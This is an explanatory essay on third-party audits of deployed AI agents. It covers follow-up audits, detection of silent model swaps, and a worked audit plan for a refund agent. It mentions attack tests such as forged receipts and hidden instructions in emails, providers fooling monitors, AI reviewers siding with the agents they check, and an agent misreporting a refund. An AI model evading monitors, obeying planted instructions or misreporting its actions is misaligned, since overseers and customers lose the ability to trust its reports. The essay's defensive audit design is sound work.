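Companies have responded much better to at least one public audit. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported that commercial programs for identifying gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, about two months before the results and the companies' names became public.

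All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best, in percentage points:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
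|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

The second test also let readers check IBM's account of its fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident.

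These faults were unusually easy to fix. The companies could train on more varied photographs, which made their products more accurate overall, and none wanted to be the only one that had not improved. By contrast, a developer may not know how to stop an agent from deceiving people, and blocking a jailbreak may also block legitimate requests. The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

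Raji and Buolamwini retested the products, while the Belfer Center researchers searched for public statements, so we can't conclude from the two studies that companies responded better in 2018 than they do now. Rerunning the tests behind the 154 findings would show how many of those faults remain, at least in models that are still available.

### Who has to follow up

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently.

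Under such procedures, if the retailer's refund agent failed a test, the retailer would have to describe its fix to the auditor by a set date. The auditor would send the forged receipt again, along with new forgeries, since the retailer might have blocked only that one image. If the agent still paid, someone would need the power to impose a penalty or suspend the agent.

ISO 42001 certification requires organizations to fix problems that auditors find, but the auditors rarely test how a model behaves. The AIUC-1 scheme for agents requires both fixes and behavioral tests.

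A developer may also control how serious a finding appears. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind's outside testers gave the company their analyses and raw data, and the company's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The developer knows its safeguards best, so its rating is useful, but readers would learn more from seeing the testers' rating as well, especially where the two differ.

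### How a correct result goes out of date

Suppose the retailer fixes the refund agent, and an auditor confirms that it refuses every forged receipt in a good set of tests. Any of these changes could make the result misleading:

| What changes | Example | What the auditor would need to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier switches to a newer version | Everything that depends on the model's behaviour |
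| Prompt | A manager tells the agent to avoid upsetting loyal customers | Whether it still refuses them when it should |
| Tool | The agent gains the ability to issue gift cards | New ways to steal from the shop |
| Permission | The limit rises from £200 to £2,000 | The possible loss from each mistake |
| Users | The retailer opens a shop in Poland | Performance on Polish receipts and messages |

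The retailer's certificate can remain valid through all five. An ISO auditor may not look again until the next yearly surveillance visit, and EU law requires a new conformity assessment only when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Brundage and colleagues write that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess the risk.

Checking that the tested model is the released model catches only some of these changes. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. That is good practice, but the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) can change while the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok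 ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Detecting a change behind the same name

Most companies that build on a language model reach it through an endpoint, the address their software sends requests to. The provider can change what runs there without changing the endpoint's name. It might update the model, compress it to save money or switch to a smaller one at busy times.

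Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect such changes. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these values. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from two periods:

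*S* = the average, over all recorded tokens, of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|.

They tested whether *S* was larger than chance would explain by pooling the readings, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating *S*. If random splits rarely give a value as large as the original, something has probably changed.

They tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models and compared it with two alternatives:

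| Method | AUROC | Cost of sampling one endpoint hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. A product built on one of these endpoints could therefore be affected by about one or two changes between yearly audits.

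Some of the changes may have been harmless. The method reacts to new hardware as well as to a new model, and it doesn't identify the cause or measure whether the answers got worse. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them.

Newer methods need only the text of the replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and reports tests on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. The method uses prompts chosen for each endpoint, and the monitor may have to choose new ones after every change. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending one fixed set of prompts to every endpoint.

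### Paying for one model and getting another

An endpoint may also have served the wrong model from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. It identified 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of the popular ones in depth.

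Of 24 endpoints at these three services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and another three gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through the official service but about 37 per cent through the resellers. Some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. An auditor who tested a model through a reseller could therefore blame or clear the wrong model.

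Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed identity test suggests a model was swapped but doesn't prove it. We also can't estimate from their results how often official providers swap models, because every endpoint that failed belonged to a reseller. A reseller that passes the test once can still switch models the next day.

A provider could make a swap harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply from the endpoint would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the replies more or less surprising together, so the auditor first adjusts for that shift. The auditor then counts the replies that remain very surprising and compares the count with a threshold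 based on honest settings.

A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When the researchers simulated a provider that swapped 10 per cent of its replies, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings.

In one of the other three combinations, the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. In that case, the test never detected a 10 per cent swap and detected a 25 per cent swap only 7 per cent of the time. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

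### Periodic, triggered and continuous checks

An auditor can return on a schedule, return after a change, or monitor the system continuously. Continuous monitoring can mean sending test prompts to an endpoint or reviewing what the agent does with real customers, and these have very different costs.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-audit | Faults anywhere in scope at the time of the visit | Faults that appear and disappear between visits | Auditors' time | Auditors see a sample of records |
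| Re-audit after a change | Effects of changes that the company reports | Changes that nobody notices or reports | Testing after each change | Auditors see records more often |
| Test prompts sent to an endpoint | A change in the model's replies | New permissions, and whether a change matters | Investigating alarms | Needs no customer data |
| Review of live activity | Harmful actions soon after they happen | Actions that the log omits or the reviewer misjudges | Reviewing large numbers of transcripts | Exposes customers' messages and payments |

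If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will last on average half the interval between audits before an auditor can find it. That is six months with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. More frequent audits shorten the delay but cost more.

Audits triggered by change focus effort where it is most useful, but they depend on someone reporting the change. The retailer can't report a model update that its supplier never mentioned. It also has a reason to call its own changes minor if each major one means paying for another audit. Combining scheduled and triggered audits can cover the gaps in each. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists broad risk assessments for February to March and August to October 2026, and separate reports on individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

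Hourly monitoring is fast, but false alarms can make it expensive. Suppose each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. With 8,760 checks a year, the retailer would get about nine false alarms from one endpoint, and a company with 50 endpoints would get about 440. If each takes an engineer two hours to investigate, the larger company would spend almost 900 hours a year on them, although the checks cost only a few dollars. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small changes.

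A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the monitor. If the same customer sends the letter "x" every hour, the provider can answer those requests with the advertised model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists resistance to such countermeasures as one property of a good test. Varied prompts that resemble ordinary requests are harder to spot, but they make the results harder to compare over time.

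Reviewing live activity is the only one of the four approaches that follows what the agent does with real customers from day to day, but it also has the worst privacy problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a tension between evaluators' need for access and developers' need to keep their systems confidential. Sharing live logs also puts customers' privacy at risk, because their complaints, addresses and bank details would pass to another company.

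The retailer could instead run the auditor's software on its own computers and send out only the alarms. This would better protect customers' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust the retailer to keep the software running and feed it every transcript. The auditor could check this by occasionally making test purchases, requesting improper refunds and confirming that each request raises an alarm.

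The retailer can use the cheapest monitor to decide when to run a more expensive test. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model on a Tuesday night, an hourly check could raise an alarm by Wednesday morning, and the retailer could retest the agent with its saved forged receipts before many customers had used the new version. But if an engineer gives the agent an unlimited payment account, the model's replies to the test prompts stay the same and the check raises no alarm. To catch that change, someone has to compare the agent's live permissions with the ones the auditor approved.

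## What would a meaningful audit of a deployed agent check?

An audit of a deployed agent has to combine several checks, because no single check would catch both a payment account with no spending limit and a new model running under the same name. Readers of the audit also need to know how much confidence its result justifies. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in January 2026, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

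### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Forecast of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable in January 2026 |
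| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
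| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, compares its decision records with what staff say, and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 draws on arms control methods, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

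The forecasts for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would start soon. AAL-2 looks feasible now, at least for a narrow question. METR's autumn assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research came close to AAL-2 in length and access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

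### Coverage and consequences

In September 2026, CDT set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment, starting from how assessment can go wrong. Assessors may overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. CDT cites New York's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

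The two proposals differ on which harms matter. Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for frontier AI companies, while CDT also considers ordinary uses of simple systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

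The AALs grade how far a reader can trust a finding, while Miranda Bogen of CDT asks what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools."

There is still a good deal of common ground. Bogen and Miles Brundage both signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies:

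- The evaluator keeps full editorial control. No AI company owns it, governs it or makes its pay depend on its findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect interests such as security and privacy.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
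- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

A retailer that rents a model from a supplier can't give an auditor access to the model itself. But it controls the prompts, the payment account and the logs, and an auditor can still learn a lot from those. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) have begun testing a toolkit for assessing systems in use. It includes an interview protocol, a matrix for rating an organisation's practices and a report template. An audit of an agent also needs to test what the agent does.

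### Claims that can turn out false

Suppose the retailer's refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It handles 50,000 cases a day, and a human has to approve any refund above £200. The retailer says the agent is safe. An auditor can't test so broad a claim, so the auditor and the retailer first replace it with narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
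| No refund above £200 goes out without a named person's approval | Every payment in the bank's records |
| The agent accepts fewer than 1 per cent of forged receipts | Tests with new forgeries |
| It refuses fewer than 2 per cent of valid claims, including those in imperfect English | Tests and a sample of real cases |
| It never shows one customer's data to another | Attacks by testers, a sample of real cases |
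| Staff can stop all refunds within five minutes | A rehearsal |

The claim about valid refunds is there because an agent that refused everybody would still pass the fraud tests. It also covers the kind of everyday harm CDT worries about. For example, a customer may lose £40 because the agent misread their English, and never complain.

The auditor should judge the thresholds as well as the results. If 2 per cent of cases involve a forged receipt, the agent sees 1,000 forgeries a day. If it accepts 1 per cent of them, it makes ten wrong refunds a day. At an average of £80 each, the retailer would lose £292,000 a year while meeting its own target. The agent may still do better than the retailer's human staff did, so the auditor should compare the two and report the result.

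*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law on large AI developers, argues that assessors should check that a developer follows its safety framework, repeat its capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework itself is adequate. Without that last step, an auditor could certify a developer for following a useless framework.

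### What the agent can reach

The auditor then lists every model, prompt, tool, data source and permission that the claims depend on. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations to monitor third-party tools, reused components and models built for other contexts. For the refund agent, these include the supplier's model, the fraud-checking service and the courier's agent.

The list has to come from the live system. The retailer's diagram shows one payment account with a £200 limit, but the payment provider's list of active accounts would also show the unlimited one. The auditor should also ask about other agents that share the model or the accounts, such as a version for shop managers with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call the failure to look for such agents "portfolio blindness."

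A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. An agent that handles 50,000 cases a day with a limit of £200 each could pay out £10 million a day if it approved everything. If refunds normally come to £300,000 a day, a daily cap of £450,000 would hold the extra loss to £150,000 a day, however badly the model behaved. An auditor can check for such a cap in a few minutes, and discovering that nobody has set one may be the most valuable finding in the audit.

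### Attackers, and days without one

| Source of trouble | Resources | What the test tries |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Image-editing software and a free evening | A forged receipt |
| Fraud ring | 500 accounts, £10,000 and software that learns from refusals | Many small refunds, and theft from other customers' accounts |
| Someone whose text the agent reads | One email or document | Hidden instructions |
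| Engineer in a hurry | Access to the settings | Removal of a limit |
| Nobody | None | A blank reply from the fraud check, a mistaken report from the courier |

The testers work on a copy of the whole system that has the live prompts, tools and permissions but sends payments to a dummy account. They score what happened to the money and the customer's account, because the agent could tell a customer it had refused a refund while the payment went through. For the fraud ring, they should report the cost of each successful theft and whether anyone at the retailer noticed the attempts.

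Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests. Otherwise, the retailer could learn the auditor's forgeries and train the agent to spot only those. The auditor should also make some test purchases on the live system, telling only one senior manager. These purchases would show whether the copy matched the live system, and the agent would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

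### How many transcripts to read

To find failures in everyday use, the auditor has to review real transcripts, and the number depends on how rare a failure the retailer wants to find. Suppose the agent mishandles one case in 10,000, or five a day. By the same arithmetic as for a test with no failures, the number of random transcripts that gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case is

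*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch only 70 per cent of the failures they read, the probability of finding a failure in a random transcript is 0.0001 × 0.7 = 0.00007. Using that probability in the formula raises the required sample to about 43,000 transcripts.

| Failure rate | Failures per day | Transcripts needed, perfect reviewers | Transcripts needed, reviewers who catch 70% |
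|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 300 | 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 30,000 | 43,000 |

The sample should be random and cover the whole audit period. The agent handles 4.5 million cases in 90 days, so a sample of 43,000 is about 1 per cent of them.

One person reading 43,000 transcripts at three minutes each would need 2,150 hours, more than a year's work. An AI reviewer could do the first pass. The sample would contain about four failures, and the reviewer would catch about three. If it also flagged 2 per cent of the sound transcripts, people would have to check 860 false alarms to find those three. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 70 hours, which an audit team can manage.

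The auditor can measure what share of failures a reviewer catches by hiding known failures among the transcripts. If the reviewer finds 70 out of 100, its true rate is probably between 60 and 78 per cent, and at 60 per cent the sample has to grow to 50,000. The planted failures should be of several kinds, because a reviewer that notices every leak of customer data but never a forged receipt could also average 70 per cent, and a larger sample wouldn't help it catch forged receipts. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI reviewers tended to side with the agents they were reviewing, so some of the planted failures should include a plausible excuse from the agent.

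Sampling is unnecessary where a program can check every case. To test the claim about approvals, the auditor can match all payments above £200 with the approval records and read only those that don't match.

### Logs the agent can't change

The review is of little use if the transcripts are incomplete or false. A program can check that each of the bank's payments matches a refund in the transcripts, and that each refund matches a payment. A payment without a transcript means that the log has a gap or that someone used another route to the money. A payment to a customer whose transcript reports a refused refund is worse, because the transcript itself may be false.

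The auditor should also check what each log entry contains. To reconstruct a failure, an investigator needs the customer's message, the documents the agent read, each tool's reply, and the model version and prompt in use at the time. A log of payments alone would not show that a forged receipt contained instructions.

The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. The auditor can have an engineer try to edit and delete entries from the agent's own account, and both attempts should fail and raise an alarm. The retailer can also store a code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the one before, so that the codes no longer match if someone later edits an entry. Tamper-evident logging is ordinary engineering for one refund agent, though Brundage and colleagues reserve it for AAL-4, where it has to cover an AI company's whole infrastructure.

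### A shutdown on a Sunday evening

An auditor might have learned from a rehearsal, but not from a written incident plan, that OpenAI's staff would fail to connect the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

The auditor plants a harmless sign of trouble, such as a burst of refunds to one test account, at a time when few managers are working. The auditor then records how long it takes for someone to notice, for the news to reach someone authorized to switch the agent off, and for the refunds to stop. The agent handles about 35 cases a minute, so in a real failure a 20-minute delay would expose about 700 customers.

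Shutting down the agent has to stop queued refunds and any second agent processing them, as well as the chat window. The rehearsal should also cover the hours afterwards, when staff have to process urgent refunds by hand, preserve the logs, and decide which customers to tell. It is an important finding if managers hesitate to stop the agent because they have no other way to serve customers.

### When the findings expire

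Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the refund agent, the auditor and the retailer could agree on these triggers:

- A new model or prompt suspends the claims about forged receipts and valid refunds until the agent passes the saved tests again, along with some new ones.
- A new tool, account or higher limit suspends the claim about approvals and requires new attacks on the whole system.
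- A move into a new country or language requires new tests of valid claims.
- A serious incident, or an unexplained jump in the daily refund total, brings the auditor back within a week.
- Everything else expires after a year.

Suspending one claim at a time is fairer than withdrawing the whole audit, and it gives the retailer less reason to hide a small change. Automated checks of the live permissions and the model should run between visits, because the person who makes a change may not realise it matters.

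### What to publish

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, considers disclosing an audit's scope and methods critical, especially while audits vary so much. For the refund agent, one page could list the dates, the version, the number of auditor days, who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor asked for and didn't get, and the result for each claim. The entry for transcripts should give the sample size and the share of planted failures that the reviewers caught.

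The retailer has a good reason to withhold a forgery that still works. The report should say that it omits one, who decided to omit it and when the details will be published. It should still disclose that a claim failed.

### What this audit would still miss

A one-in-a-million failure would happen about every 20 days, and a sample of 43,000 would probably not contain one. The audit also couldn't explain why the model behaves as it does, since that would require the supplier's training data or access to the model's internals. The test results could be misleading if the model recognised the tests, though reviewing real transcripts reduces that problem without removing it.

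Some harm leaves no transcript, because a customer who gives up after reading the agent's opening message, or who goes to the bank instead, may never appear as a case. This audit also would not reliably expose a retailer that set out to deceive its auditor because, like AAL-2, it assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

### Cost for small firms

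An audit like this might take 60 auditor days. At £1,000 a day, the retailer would pay £60,000, or about a third of a penny for each of its 18 million cases a year. A shop with 50 cases a day would pay more than £3 a case for the same audit, which could easily exceed what its agent saves. CDT's warning about "regulatory moats" applies, because rules that only large companies can afford protect them from smaller rivals.

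But the small shop doesn't need the same audit. It has about 18,000 cases a year, so it could not collect 43,000 transcripts in a year, and a one-in-10,000 failure would happen about twice a year. The owner can review every refund above £50 in person and cap the daily total at a sum the shop can afford to lose. The agent's vendor can pay for the attacks on the parts that all its customers share and give those customers the results. Each shop would then need to check only its own accounts, limits and logs.

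Outside funding could cover some of the remaining audit costs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would help most where a small firm's agent can do serious harm that a low spending limit wouldn't prevent, as in a clinic.

### False reassurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes customers or managers less careful. Brundage co-founded the non-profit AVERI to promote audits of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he warns that impossible deadlines and the hope of profit could lead auditors to produce huge numbers of poor audits.

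Standards for auditors' independence can also reassure people too much. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations. In Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the audited company, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get invited back. AVERI staff helped write the standard, and Brundage describes it as an early "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious successor.

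Tighter disclosure rules would close some of these loopholes but not the last one, which assigning auditors would do more to address. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

Making auditors liable for false assurance would give them another reason to be careful, but it could also narrow their work. NTIA reports one commenter's view that auditors who face liability should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor who followed that advice could check whether a person approved every refund above £200, but might avoid judging whether the agent is good enough at spotting forgeries. The retailer needs both answers. The simplest protection for readers is a report that gives each claim its own result and has no overall pass.

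### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence object to evaluation regimes altogether because, in their view, such regimes let a company go ahead unless an outsider shows that its system is dangerous. They think the company should have to prove its system is safe first, since leading experts warn of human extinction and disagree about how to make advanced AI safe. They add that evaluations are of little use without laws that require action on the results, and that evaluators draw money and attention away from passing them.

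Defenders of evaluation reply that the law determines who carries the burden of proof, and that a law requiring proof of safety would need people who can check the proof. In 1938, the US Congress began requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. In 1962, it added a requirement for evidence that the drug worked and made the regulator's approval a condition of sale. Each step relied on expertise that already existed. This is a good reply to the charge that evaluators are useless without stronger laws, but it doesn't address the worry that their work makes such laws seem less urgent. I know of no evidence that settles whether it does.

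The objectors are right that the wording of a conclusion can shift the burden of proof. Suppose the refund agent accepts two of 300 forged receipts. The measured rate is 0.7 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 per cent. An auditor who looks for proof of danger will accurately report no evidence that the agent breaches its 1 per cent limit, while one who asks the retailer to support its claim will report, just as accurately, that the claim is not yet established. Only the second report gives the retailer a reason to do more testing.

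Nobody yet knows how to prove that the most capable models won't cause a catastrophe, so strictly requiring proof would amount to a ban on building them. Many of the objectors want such a ban. An audit can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose by waiting.

A retailer can meet the burden much more easily because its agent's mistakes are small and mostly reversible. It could start the agent with a £20 limit and have staff approve anything above that. It would raise the limit to £50, and later to £200, only after the tests and the transcripts supported its claims at the lower limit.
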